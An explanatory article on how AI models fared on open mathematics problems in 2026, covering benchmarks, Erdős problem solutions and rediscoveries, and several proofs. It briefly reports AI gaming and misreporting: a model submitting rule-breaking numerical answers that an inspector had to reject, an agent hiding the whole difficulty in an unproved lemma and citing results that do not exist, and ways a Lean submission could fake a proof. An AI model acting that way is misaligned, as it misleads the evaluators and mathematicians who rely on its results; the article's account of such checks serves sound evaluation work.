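$$k_n = \lfloor n/2 \rfloor + k_{\lfloor n/2 \rfloor} + k_{\lfloor (n+1)/2 \rfloor}$$

The brackets mean rounding down, so $k_2 = 3$, as in the example, and $k_{15} = 43$. The task was to write a program that beats $k_n$ by some constant factor and already improves on it at $n = 15$, so its hypergraph for 15 needed at least 44 points.

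In March 2026 Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve an open problem about hypergraphs. Will Brian, the mathematician who had contributed the problem, confirmed the solution. In a comment printed in Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs*, he called it exciting and said he had wondered about the same approach, but it had "seemed hard to work out". So the result was new, but the model's contribution was to work out an approach that a specialist had already considered.

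Epoch then gave other models four attempts each at the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each solved it twice and Claude Opus 4.6 solved it once, while three older or weaker models never did. Four attempts are too few to show that a model lacks the ability, because a model that succeeds a quarter of the time would fail all four 32% of the time.

Epoch removed the problem on 31 July because it decided the problem had never been notable enough, regardless of the merits of the AI solution. The editorial board had tried to rate problems conservatively to avoid downgrading one after a model solved it. The tiers are useful, but they are opinions, which can change once a problem turns out to be solvable.

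### Exact formulas and broken records

HorizonMath, a benchmark by Wang, Motwani and colleagues, has 113 problems. AI agents searched the literature for candidates and human experts narrowed them down, which was much cheaper than commissioning problems from mathematicians. Ten have known solutions and are used for calibration. Solving any of the others requires finding an object nobody has found, improving on a published record, or deriving an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can so far only approximate.

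One of the formula problems starts from an integral in a 2024 paper on spinors, which are objects used in quantum physics. After a change of variable, the problem is to evaluate

$$I_0 = \frac{8\sqrt 2}{\pi}\int_0^1 \frac{t\,(1+t)}{(1+t^2)^3}\,\big(2E(t^2) - (1-t^2)K(t^2)\big)\,dt \approx 1.77425$$

Here $K$ and $E$ are elliptic integrals, standard functions that first arose in calculating the length of an ellipse. The paper gave no simpler expression. GPT-5.4 Pro found one in terms of the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions:

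$$I_0 = \frac{\Gamma(1/4)^2}{8\sqrt\pi} + \frac{\Gamma(3/4)^2}{\sqrt\pi}$$

The two sides of the formula agree to 140 digits. The accompanying derivation transforms the integral step by step using classical identities, so the result recombines textbook tools. It also isn't clear that anyone had tried hard to find the formula before. A paper that leaves an integral unevaluated is much weaker evidence of difficulty than two teams trying and failing.

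The verifier accepts a formula if it matches the true value to 20 digits, or to as many digits as anyone has verified. An accepted formula is therefore very well supported but unproven. A model could cheat by returning a program that computes the integral numerically, so another AI model inspects each answer and rejects any that uses numerical integration, infinite series or hard-coded constants.

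GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's programming tool Codex, solved 10 problems. Another 50 of its answers had the right value but broke the rules. Without the inspector, it would have scored 53% instead of 9%, so mistakes by the inspector could change the scores considerably.

GPT-5.6 Sol, at its maximum setting, scored highest of the nine models tested, solving 13 problems (11.5%). Seven of those were among the ten problems with known solutions, so the model may have remembered the answers. It solved six of the 103 unsolved problems, or about 6%. GPT-5.4 Pro had found three of those six, and experts have checked all of them. The nine models did not include GPT-6 Astra, so these scores probably understate what the leading models can do now.

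Most mathematics does not fit this kind of test, because a typical open problem asks for a proof of a general statement, which no program can check case by case.

### Sixty-eight conjectures in Lean

A formal proof can settle a general statement, and a test that asks for one can include false conjectures because the model may prove the negation. For one such test, FrontierMath Erdős, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues Erdős problems, chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open in August 2026. He picked those that seemed hardest and most interesting, and required that a human solution would have merited a paper in a high-level journal. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports his rough estimate that AI had by then solved three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

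The choice of problems reflects one mathematician's taste, as Bloom admits. Seven of them concern Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which all sums of two members are different. Another problem asks how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 share a colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, and the benchmark counts each possibility as a separate conjecture, although a proof of any one would settle all three.

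Volunteers and Google DeepMind staff had already written 50 of the conjectures in Lean. AI translated the other 18, and Bloom compared each translation with the original problem.

Lean can accept a submission that does not prove the conjecture. The submission can prove a theorem that merely resembles the conjecture, change a definition so that the conjecture becomes trivial, or declare the conjecture to be an axiom. It can also contain code that runs while Lean processes the file and changes the result. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore use Comparator, a checker from the organisation that develops Lean. Comparator compares the statement and every definition it uses with a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and then runs the whole proof through Lean's kernel again. These checks run in a separate container, an isolated software environment that receives nothing from the model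 except the text of its proof.

Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved problems 74 and 126. The other four models solved none of the problems. They were two older OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two Anthropic models (Claude Fable 5 and its successor, 5.1).

By itself, two against zero proves little. If two models were equally good and solved two problems between them, the same model would get both about half the time. But Adamczewski and Bloom later gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and varying tools, and it solved problem 74 in all six of its attempts and problem 126 in all four. A model that solves these two so reliably almost certainly does have an ability that the other four lacked. The further attempts also produced three more solutions:

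| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The main run produced the cheaper disproof of problem 1, but the team did not count it because it went over the $300 limit at the model's real prices.

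### What a solution costs

Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at roughly 10,000 dollars, based on 300 dollars an attempt and a 3% success rate. In the actual run, each of the 65 failures cost at least 545 dollars at the model's real prices, for a total of over 36,000 dollars. The run produced three solutions if problem 1 counts, so each cost about 12,000 dollars, more than the estimate.

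The attempts cost over $220,000 in total and solved five problems, or about $44,000 per solution. Most of the extra money went on conjectures the model never solved, including 56 on which it completed 172 attempts. More spending led to more solutions, but the cost of each rose steeply. Problems 548 and 571 also show how much a single attempt depends on luck, since a model that solves a problem one time in three will usually appear unable to solve it if it is tried only once.

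The budget also covers writing the proof in Lean. A model may find a correct argument and then run out of money formalising it, especially if the argument uses a theorem that Lean's library lacks. When an OpenAI model refuted Erdős's conjecture about distances in the plane, the ordinary proof took 18 pages and a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines. The 3% score is therefore a lower limit on the model's mathematical ability at this price.

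### What GPT-6 Astra found

Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of $n$ whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4, 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest member must be at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. In the best human construction, the largest member was about 0.22 times $2^n$. GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be made as small as one likes if $n$ is large enough. Its proof used a sequence of matrices. Bloom later restated the argument in terms of lattices, a more natural setting for it.

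The proof of problem 548 is short enough to outline. A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined by edges, and a tree is a connected graph without loops. Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured in 1962 that a graph with $n$ points contains every tree on $k$ points, for any $k$ up to $n$, as soon as it has more than $\frac{k-2}{2}n$ edges. GPT-6 Astra counted something in two ways. Put the points in any order $v_1, \ldots, v_n$ and mark a later point $v_j$ that shares an edge with $v_1$. If the graph has $m$ edges, the number of ways to do this is exactly

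$$2m\,(n-1)!$$

because there are $2m$ choices for the joined pair, $n-1$ places for $v_j$, and $(n-2)!$ orders for the rest. The model then proved by induction that for any tree $T$ on $k$ points, the same number is at most

$$C(T) + (k-2)\,n!$$

where $C(T)$ counts the cases in which the points from $v_1$ to $v_j$ contain a copy of $T$ that starts at $v_1$. If the graph contains no copy of $T$, then $C(T) = 0$. Dividing both sides by $2(n-1)!$ leaves $m \le \frac{k-2}{2}n$, so a graph with more edges must contain $T$.

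The proof uses double counting and induction, which are among the first techniques that students of combinatorics learn. The new part is the choice of what to count, which specialists had missed for more than 60 years. The use of familiar techniques hardly matters when testing for recall, because nobody had a proof for the model to remember.

Adamczewski and Bloom are more cautious about how new the ideas are. They consider the proof of problem 571 the hardest of the five, and say it will take time to work out how it relates to the large literature on the question.

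### Nine statements, seven problems

A little over three months before Epoch announced FrontierMath Erdős, a Google DeepMind team published *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026), a test of formal proof on a much larger and less selective collection. The team ran an agent on all 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems that volunteers and colleagues had written by then, and it solved nine.

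The agent starts from a Lean file with the theorem and a placeholder for the proof. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafts a proof, Lean returns error messages, and the model revises the draft. A draft can leave placeholders for smaller steps, which the agent passes to AlphaProof, a program that DeepMind trained to prove theorems in Lean. Ten copies of the agent work in parallel and share their drafts. A cheaper model ranks the drafts so that the copies work more on the promising ones.

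Adamczewski and Bloom went through the nine statements in the headline count and found that they belong to seven problems, because the collection splits some problems into parts and includes variants. Four of the seven are unambiguously solved. Of the other three, problem 12 still has an open part, the agent had proved only a variant of problem 138, and whether problem 741 is solved depends on what Erdős meant by "density".

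The same word caused a similar difficulty in Problem 125. The problem concerns sums of two numbers, one whose base-3 digits are only 0s and 1s and one whose base-4 digits are only 0s and 1s. The question is whether these sums make up a positive share of the whole numbers. The share among the first $N$ numbers may never settle down as $N$ grows, so the question must specify whether it concerns the limit, the lowest level to which the share keeps returning, or the highest. The first Lean version used the limit, and the agent found a valid proof. The team then judged that the question should concern the lowest level and corrected the statement, and the agent proved that this level is zero.

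Tsoukalas and colleagues also had Gemini translate 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences into Lean. To catch bad translations, the agent first had to prove that each formal definition produced the first few terms of the sequence. It then proved 44 conjectures that passed a manual review. Most of these probably matter little to mathematicians, but they make a useful test of memory. When a later benchmark reused the conjectures, giving the model an offline library of mathematics papers did not improve its accuracy. The model's accuracy was evidently not limited by an inability to look up answers, though a model may still have remembered useful techniques.

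The team acknowledges that the figure of "a few hundred dollars" per Erdős problem leaves out the failed attempts. If each of the 353 attempts had cost 300 dollars, the nine solutions would have cost nearly 12,000 dollars apiece.

A simpler version of the agent, without AlphaProof or shared drafts, later solved the same nine problems. The team tried it only on those nine, so its performance on the other 344 is unknown. In the failed attempts that the team examined, the agent often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem. It also cited results from the literature that do not exist. A referee might miss either fault in an ordinary written proof, but Lean does not accept a proof with a gap.

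### Conjectures drawn at random

Many conjectures are hard to state in Lean, so people have to check their solutions. First Proof needed thirty reviewers for two days to grade at most 50 solutions, from five systems on ten problems, which is at least 1.2 working days of an expert's time per solution. Those reviewers also had a human proof to compare with, and open problems have none. Automated tests also involve experts. Epoch counts a solution to one of its Open Problems only after a mathematician has confirmed it, and Tsoukalas and colleagues had experts compare every solved Lean statement with the original conjecture.

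In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) studied how AI models do on ordinary conjectures rather than ones picked for a test. They collected conjectures from mathematics preprints, most of which had appeared since February 2026. They used AI models to remove conjectures that seemed to be solved already, which left 1,924. They then drew 200 papers at random and one conjecture from each, so that papers with many conjectures would not dominate the sample.

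GPT-5.6 Sol tried all 200 problems, with access to the full paper and web search. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro then tried the ones left over, and GPT-6 Astra Pro tried those that still remained. The two later models saw the earlier attempts but could not search the web.

| Model | Conjectures tried | Counterexamples offered | Proofs offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 49 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 | 11 |
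| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 | 11 |

The models offered answers to 125 of the 200 conjectures, and each attempt typically cost less than two dollars. At First Proof's pace, experts would need about 150 working days to review that many answers. Jenne and colleagues instead had a fresh copy of the same model check each answer, and 84% passed. A copy is likely to miss the same errors as the original, and the team warns against reading these figures as rates of newly solved problems.

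An AI reviewer also assessed how much the answers contributed. It rated about 60% of the accepted counterexamples from the first two rounds as "off-the-shelf", meaning that any specialist would try them first. The rest were standard constructions. In the third round, five out of six were less obvious modifications of known objects.

Some counterexamples were so simple that they probably didn't address the conjecture its authors intended. One was a graph with a single point, and another was the trivial group, which has only one element. If a mathematician simply forgot to write "with at least two elements", a model that exploits the omission has not discovered anything about the intended conjecture. The models had instructions to read each conjecture as its authors intended.

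Recall was a problem with some of the proofs. Nine were for conjectures that a later preprint or a revised version of the original paper had already settled, though the model gave an independent argument in three of these cases. The first model had made a median of 40 search queries per conjecture, so it had many chances to find published solutions. Other proofs followed almost immediately from known theorems. Some looked original to the team, but its members are not specialists in most of the fields involved.

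The rates of about 60% here and 3% on FrontierMath Erdős can both be right, because the two tests use different kinds of open problems. Mathematicians often put a conjecture in a paper without having spent much time on it, whereas Bloom picked problems that had mostly resisted decades of work. The difference in grading also matters, because a plausible argument with a hidden gap can pass an AI reviewer but not Lean.

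### How the tests age

An open problem can test for discovery only until somebody publishes a solution, and solutions now arrive quickly. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved, including the five above. Many of the 17 solutions were in OpenAI's October release of AI proofs. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 results in that release, some of them partial, from about 4,000 problems posed. A quarter of the benchmark had been solved in under three months, although no model had solved that share under the benchmark's own limits.

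Future models will train on these solutions. Epoch avoids this in FrontierMath: Open Problems by retiring each problem once someone solves it, but then it can't compare a new model with an old one on the same questions. HorizonMath has published its models' solutions along with the problems, so a later model may reproduce the formula for $I_0$ from its training data.

Adamczewski and Bloom propose that when a new model is tested on FrontierMath Erdős, they can discard every conjecture solved before the model's training cutoff and compare all models on the rest. As of late October, Epoch had not needed to do this, because the latest published cutoff of any model it had tested was June 2026, before the first conjecture was solved.

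The correction will keep the comparison fair but make it much less informative. If a new model has a cutoff in November 2026, at least 17 conjectures must be dropped, leaving at most 51. Both of the conjectures GPT-6 Astra solved are among those dropped, so its score falls from 2 out of 68 to 0 out of at most 51, and it can no longer be distinguished from the four models that solved nothing. Easier problems also tend to be solved first, so the remaining ones will be harder on average, and a new model could be considerably better than its predecessors and still score zero.

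Discarding solved conjectures doesn't remove everything a model could have learned from them, either. The idea that settles one problem about Sidon sets might help with the other six, and a later model would have been trained on it. Using that idea on an unsolved problem would still count as discovery, but the later model would have had a better starting point than the earlier one. Failures are easier to interpret, because a new model that can't solve problem 74 even after its solution has been published is probably weaker at mathematics than GPT-6 Astra was.

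New problems could replace the old ones. Jenne and colleagues add new conjectures to their collection every week, but nobody knows in advance which are hard. Problems that specialists have tried and failed to solve for decades are much better evidence, but their supply is limited.

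## Erdős problems: new solutions and forgotten ones

The 68 conjectures of FrontierMath Erdős come from a collection of more than 1,200 problems, and many people judge AI's progress in mathematics by how much of the collection it has solved. The whole collection is a less reliable test than the 68, because some problems it lists as open have had published solutions for decades. Since late 2025, researchers, companies and hobbyists have tried AI models on hundreds of the problems. Several times, someone announced a new solution and someone else then found an old one, so the collection provides real cases of rediscovery being mistaken for discovery.

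### What "open" means on Bloom's website

Thomas Bloom began his list of Erdős problems in early 2023 because he struggled to track which ones people had solved and which they had forgotten. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), he made it for himself and put it online mostly so he could consult it anywhere. The list still reflects his own knowledge of the literature, since "open" only means "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it", as Bloom explained in a post quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025).

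Erdős published more than 1,500 papers and left his questions in many places. Sawhney and Sellke point out in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that the solutions are just as scattered. Nobody could know every relevant paper, and mathematicians have wasted a good deal of effort on problems that somebody had already solved.

Even Erdős lost track of the prizes he had offered. Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* retells Carl Pomerance's story about his colleague Helmut Maier, who told Erdős about a theorem Maier had recently proved. Erdős wondered whether he had offered a prize for it. They went to the library and found that he had promised 100 dollars.

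A solution can also be in a paper whose authors didn't know that anyone had asked the question, as when a remark in a 1981 paper answered problem 1089. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on Bloom's site went from open to solved, and some of those solutions were years old. Other collections also include questions that have already been answered. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a set of research problems for testing AI, dropped a question in group theory after a review found the answer in the literature.

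### Ten "solutions" in October 2025

In mid-October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that GPT-5, working on 21 Erdős problems, had identified ten that were "listed as open" and made substantial progress on the other eleven. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then made a stronger claim. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, he announced that GPT-5 had "just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and added that they had all been open for decades.

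Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found papers he didn't know about that solved the problems. Weil deleted the post.

The press then overstated the case in the other direction. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". But Sawhney and Sellke wrote a month later only that they had used the model to find published solutions to ten problems and partial progress, also published, on ten more. On their account, GPT-5 had done a literature search, and the claim of originality came from Weil's post.

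The model had not worked out any of the solutions, so this was not even rediscovery. It was still useful, because marking an already solved problem as closed saves other people from working on it. Recognising that a paper answers a question it never mentions also takes some mathematical understanding.

### Seven hundred problems and thirteen answers

The Google DeepMind audit of January 2026 gives a fuller picture, because the team tried a large part of the collection and reported the failures. Its agent, Aletheia, worked on 700 problems that the site listed as open. An AI checker narrowed the output to 212 candidate solutions, and human reviewers found 63 of them technically correct. Of these, 50 solved a misreading of the problem, often one that made it trivial. Only 13, about one in 16 of the candidates that passed the AI check, answered the question Erdős had meant to ask.

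Then the team had to find out whether the 13 answers were new, and its count changed within a week. When Feng and colleagues first posted their paper on 29 January 2026, they counted five apparently new solutions and eight that were already in the literature. The revision of 5 February moved one problem, number 935, from the first group to the second:

| Kind of result | 29 January | 5 February |
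|---|---|---|
| New solution to the whole problem | 2 | 2 |
| New solution to part of the problem | 3 | 2 |
| Solution by the agent, with an earlier one found afterwards | 3 | 4 |
| Published solution located by the agent | 5 | 5 |

The revised paper therefore has four new solutions and nine known ones. Its abstract still gives the counts as five and eight, and a note on the revision says that the change brought the number of autonomous solutions "down to 5".

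Problem 935 concerns the powerful part of a number, which is what remains after removing every prime that divides it only once. For example, $8 \times 9 \times 10 = 720 = 2^4 \times 3^2 \times 5$, so its powerful part is $2^4 \times 3^2 = 144$. One of the problem's three questions asks whether the powerful part of $n(n+1)(n+2)$ can exceed $n^2$ by as large a factor as one likes. Aletheia used the equation

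$$x^2 - 8y^2 = 1$$

which has infinitely many solutions in whole numbers. If $n = 8y^2$, then $n+1 = x^2$, and neither number loses anything when one takes its powerful part. This already gives a powerful part of about $n^2$. The agent then showed that $n+2$ can be made divisible by the square of an arbitrarily large prime, which supplies the extra factor.

After the paper came out, Wouter van Doorn, a regular contributor to Bloom's site, pointed out that problem 367 is almost the same question. Van Doorn had posted the same construction there on 20 November 2025. Before van Doorn pointed this out, Feng and colleagues had called the argument well known to experts and about as hard as an exercise for graduate students.

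Most of the four results that remained new are modest too. Problem 654 is whether, given $n$ points in the plane with no four on a circle, one of the points must have nearly $n$ different distances to the others. Aletheia found a counterexample with half the points on a vertical axis, at plus and minus powers of 3, and half on a horizontal axis, at plus and minus powers of 2. Each point is equally far from the plus and minus copies on the other axis, so it has at most about three quarters of $n$ different distances. Feng and colleagues remark that such a simple counterexample makes one wonder how carefully anyone had thought about the problem. They conclude that the 13 problems had stayed open because of obscurity rather than difficulty.

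### Subconscious plagiarism

Feng and colleagues call it "subconscious plagiarism" when a model reproduces an argument from its training data without a citation, and its user has no way of knowing that there is a source. The idea comes from human memory, since a person can reproduce an argument from a half-remembered lecture and sincerely believe it is original.

They think this very likely happened with problem 1089, which asks how many points in $d$-dimensional space are enough to guarantee $n$ different distances. According to its reasoning log, the agent never opened the 1981 paper by Bannai and Bannai that contains the answer. But it mentioned that paper's sequel many times and openly took the upper bound in its solution from it. A model that can recall the sequel this well was probably also trained on the earlier paper, or on something that cites it.

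On problem 935, by contrast, the agent can't have copied van Doorn's comment, because the comment appeared after the underlying model's training cutoff and the logs show that the agent did not open the page during its run. It may still have seen the same trick in an older text, since the construction uses standard facts about a famous equation.

Aletheia's solution to Problem 659 falls between new and forgotten. A 2014 blog post by Adam Sheffer contains essentially the same result, but its argument omits one of the four-point arrangements that a full solution must exclude. Aletheia also dealt with that arrangement, and the log shows no visit to the blog. The model may have remembered most of the argument and supplied the missing case, or worked out everything itself.

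Logs can show that an agent looked up a solution, but not whether the model remembered one from training. It is much better evidence against recall if the earlier solution was published after the model's training cutoff, but most forgotten solutions are older than that.

### From "most unambiguous" to a theorem of 1936

In December 2025, Kevin Barreto, then an undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had left university without a degree, began giving GPT-5.2 batches of Erdős problems. On Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof for problem 333, believing it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved autonomously before any human. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted he had "fallen for this twice now" and asked everyone on the site to search the literature harder.

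Problem 281 misled more experienced people. In 1980, Erdős and Ronald Graham considered an infinite list of spacings $n_1 < n_2 < \ldots$, with one sequence of evenly spaced whole numbers for each spacing. They supposed that, wherever the sequences start, together they miss only a negligible share of the whole numbers. They asked whether, for any $\varepsilon > 0$, some finite part of the list covers all but a share $\varepsilon$, wherever the sequences start.

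In January 2026 Neel Somani obtained a solution to an Erdős problem from GPT-5.2 Pro. The proof used ergodic theory, the study of long-run averages. Terence Tao checked the delicate steps, where earlier models would probably have made mistakes, and found them correct. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports that Tao called the result "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of an AI solving an open problem.

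Another contributor to the site then found a much shorter route through a little-known theorem of Rogers. Kucheriaviy (2026), in *An Analogue of Rogers' Theorem on Sieving in Commutative Rings*, states it as

$$d\Big(\bigcup_{j=1}^{r}(a_j+H_j)\Big) \;\ge\; d\Big(\bigcup_{j=1}^{r}H_j\Big)$$

Here $H_j$ is the set of multiples of $n_j$, $a_j$ is the amount it is shifted by, and $d$ is the share of whole numbers covered. In words, the sequences cover least when they all start at zero. For example, the multiples of 2 and of 4 cover half of the whole numbers, but if the multiples of 4 are shifted by one, the two sequences cover three quarters.

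It is therefore enough to answer the question for sequences that start at zero. Harold Davenport and Erdős had done that in 1936. They showed that if the multiples of an infinite list of numbers cover almost everything, then the multiples of a long enough finite part of the list cover all but $\varepsilon$. Erdős evidently did not know Rogers' theorem when he posed the problem, or he would have seen that his own earlier result answered it.

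Tao moved the problem to the part of his public list for AI solutions with comparable earlier literature, while noting that the model's proof was "rather different" from the older one. Both judgments seem right. The answer to problem 281 had followed easily from published results for decades, so the result was hardly a discovery, but the different argument makes it unlikely that the model was reproducing the old proof. Establishing this took someone who happened to know an obscure theorem, because checking that the proof was correct could not have shown it.

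Such reversals are common. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) summarises Tao's list, where volunteers record AI work on the Erdős problems. By one count, AI worked more or less alone in 57 entries for which nobody has found comparable literature and in 24 for which somebody later did. About 30% of the results that at first looked new turned out to have a precursor, though not always a full solution. Further searches for precursors of the 57 can only raise that share.

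### Problem 1196

A set of whole numbers is primitive if no member divides another, as in 2, 5, 9, 21. In 1966 Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that for a primitive set $A$ whose members are all at least $x$,

$$\sum_{n \in A} \frac{1}{n \log n} \le 1 + o(1)$$

where $o(1)$ stands for something that shrinks to zero as $x$ grows. The best bound that anyone had proved was about 1.399, by Jared Duker Lichtman. In April 2026 Price gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro, which produced a proof in about 80 minutes, and Bloom, in *Erdős Problem #1196*, credits the model with the solution.

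The proof uses a standard function of number theory, the von Mangoldt function $\Lambda$. It equals $\log p$ for any power of a prime $p$ and zero for every other number, and it satisfies

$$\sum_{q \mid n} \Lambda(q) = \log n$$

where the sum runs over the divisors of $n$. The fractions $\Lambda(q)/\log n$ therefore add up to 1, and one can treat them as probabilities. Start at $n$, divide by a divisor $q$ chosen with probability $\Lambda(q)/\log n$, and repeat. From 12, this process moves to 6 with probability 0.28, to 3 with probability 0.28 and to 4 with probability 0.44.

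Each number on such a path divides the one before it, so a path can contain at most one member of a primitive set. The probabilities of visiting each member of $A$ therefore add up to at most 1. The conjecture follows once the process is set up to visit each large $n$ with a probability very close to $1/(n \log n)$.

Tao (2026), in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, explains that much earlier work had in effect used a cruder process, which always divides by the largest prime factor. That process does not fit the weight $1/(n \log n)$, and a simple argument using it gives a bound of only about 1.78. Tao calls the switch to the von Mangoldt process the key innovation. In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, he says that the model did not begin with the same standard moves as everyone who had worked on the problem. The model's write-up was poor, and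 experts had to work out what it meant.

The checks here went well beyond those on problem 281. The company Math Inc. formalised a version of the proof in Lean. Lichtman, who held the previous record and knew the literature as well as anyone, helped to write the paper on the new method, *Primitive Sets and von Mangoldt Chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026). The paper says that the method seems to have escaped notice since a paper by Erdős in 1935. It also uses the method to settle several other open conjectures, including Erdős problem 1217, and to shorten the proof of a theorem that Lichtman published in 2023. These further uses are better evidence of novelty than any failed search, because if such a widely useful method had been in print, someone would probably have applied it to these problems already.

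The contributors also tried to find out how the model had arrived at the idea. OpenAI shows users only a summary of a model's reasoning. Tao read the summary and found that the model had considered random chains of divisors early on, dropped them, looked for counterexamples and then returned to them. The von Mangoldt function, the decisive ingredient, did not appear in the summary. Another user had a second model audit the 55 pages of reasoning, but Tao found the result inconclusive on the steps that mattered.

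Tao suggested that the model had been "lucky", since closely related processes give probabilities with awkward extra factors. Another contributor to the page replied that this process works for a structural reason, but also suspected some luck in finding it. A third had asked a model to reconstruct the proof and saw it move towards the logarithm because the sums would not simplify otherwise. Any of these explanations could be right. Price and Barreto had also tried many problems by then, so a lucky success on one of them is less surprising than it would be on a single attempt.

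The solution to Problem 1196 is a good discovery, although the ideas it uses were already known. The formula for $\Lambda$ is standard in textbooks on analytic number theory, and combinatorialists had long used random chains to bound sets of this type.

### Why Bloom distrusts the tally

Bloom hoped that modern techniques would clear away the obscure problems and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems" that marked the limits of knowledge. He never meant the collection to be a test of AI. Until the obscure problems are gone, solved problems may range from exercises that nobody had tried to questions that specialists had failed to solve for 60 years, and a simple tally gives them equal weight.

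Changes in the tally also reflect more than new solutions. Between the end of October 2025 and August 2026, the number of problems listed on the site rose from 1,105 to 1,217, while the number open fell from 685 to 652. The number of solved problems rose by 145, but the number of open ones fell by only 33 because Bloom kept adding problems. Some of the 145 were marked solved because somebody found the solution in an old paper.

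Bloom also objects that failures go unreported. The Decoder describes a database, compiled by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven, in which AI attempts on Erdős problems succeed only 1–2% of the time. *From Solvers to Research* warns against reading the Google audit's similar figure, 13 out of 700, as a success rate, because it includes published solutions that the agent merely located and relies on unverified "open" labels. Counting only the four new results, some of them partial, would give a rate of 0.6%.

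The collection also covers a narrow range of mathematics, mostly number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models do comparatively well. Bloom told Physics World that, as far as he knew, AI had not done anything interesting in category theory, a much more abstract field. Even a famous success like the refutation of the unit distance conjecture is little evidence of how models would do in category theory.

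Bloom's 68-conjecture test with Epoch AI addresses several of these objections by using a fixed set of problems, a fixed budget and a fixed standard of proof. It can't address his objection, reported in Quanta Magazine, that people without much mathematical training now post AI-written and AI-checked papers of 100 to 200 pages that "no human is going to read". Lean can confirm that such a proof is correct, but someone has to understand the argument to tell whether it is in an old paper under another name.

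## Judging the large mathematical results of 2026

A famous problem is much less likely than an obscure one to have a forgotten solution, because many specialists would have had reason to notice the solution. AI models solved many famous problems in 2026, which shows that AI can extend mathematics. It is harder to establish where the models' ideas came from, because someone has to go through each proof and find the earlier work behind every step. Specialists have done this most thoroughly for a problem about distances in the plane.

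### The unit distance problem

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. A row of points gives $n-1$ such pairs, and a square grid gives about $2n$. Erdős found that a rescaled grid does somewhat better. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, and that the number of pairs is at most $n^{1+o(1)}$, where $o(1)$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. The best proven upper bound, from 1984, is about $n^{4/3}$.

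In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture. OpenAI (2026) announced that there is a fixed $\varepsilon > 0$ such that, for infinitely many values of $n$, some arrangement of $n$ points has at least $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ pairs at unit distance. The number theorist Will Sawin then showed that $\varepsilon$ can be 0.014. At that value, the number of points must grow by a factor of about $10^{50}$ for the number of unit distances per point to grow fivefold. This still disproves the conjecture, which ruled out any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, however small.

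Erdős's own construction uses numbers that can be written as a sum of two squares in many ways. Two points on an ordinary grid are $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$ apart, where $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of steps across and up. Since $65 = 1^2+8^2 = 4^2+7^2$, a point well inside the grid has 16 others at distance $\sqrt{65}$, counting all signs and orders. Shrinking the grid by a factor of $\sqrt{65}$ makes those distances 1.

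The number 65 works well because it is $5 \times 13$, and both primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Multiplying by another prime of this kind doubles the count from 16 to 32, but it also makes the distance longer, so the grid needs many more points to contain it. The next such primes are 17, 29 and 37, and they keep getting larger, which is why the exponent in Erdős's bound falls back towards 1.

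The model's construction keeps the primes fixed and changes the number system. One can treat the grid points as Gaussian integers, numbers of the form $a+bi$ with $i^2=-1$. Here 5 is no longer prime, because it equals $(2+i)(2-i)$. Dividing one factor by the other gives

$$\frac{2+i}{2-i} = \frac{3+4i}{5}$$

which lies at distance exactly 1 from zero. The fractions built from Gaussian integers are the simplest example of the kind of number field the proof needs. Larger fields have a higher degree, and in a suitable field of degree $2f$ a single prime can break into $f$ pairs of factors instead of one. Each pair offers a choice, so the choices multiply as the degree grows.

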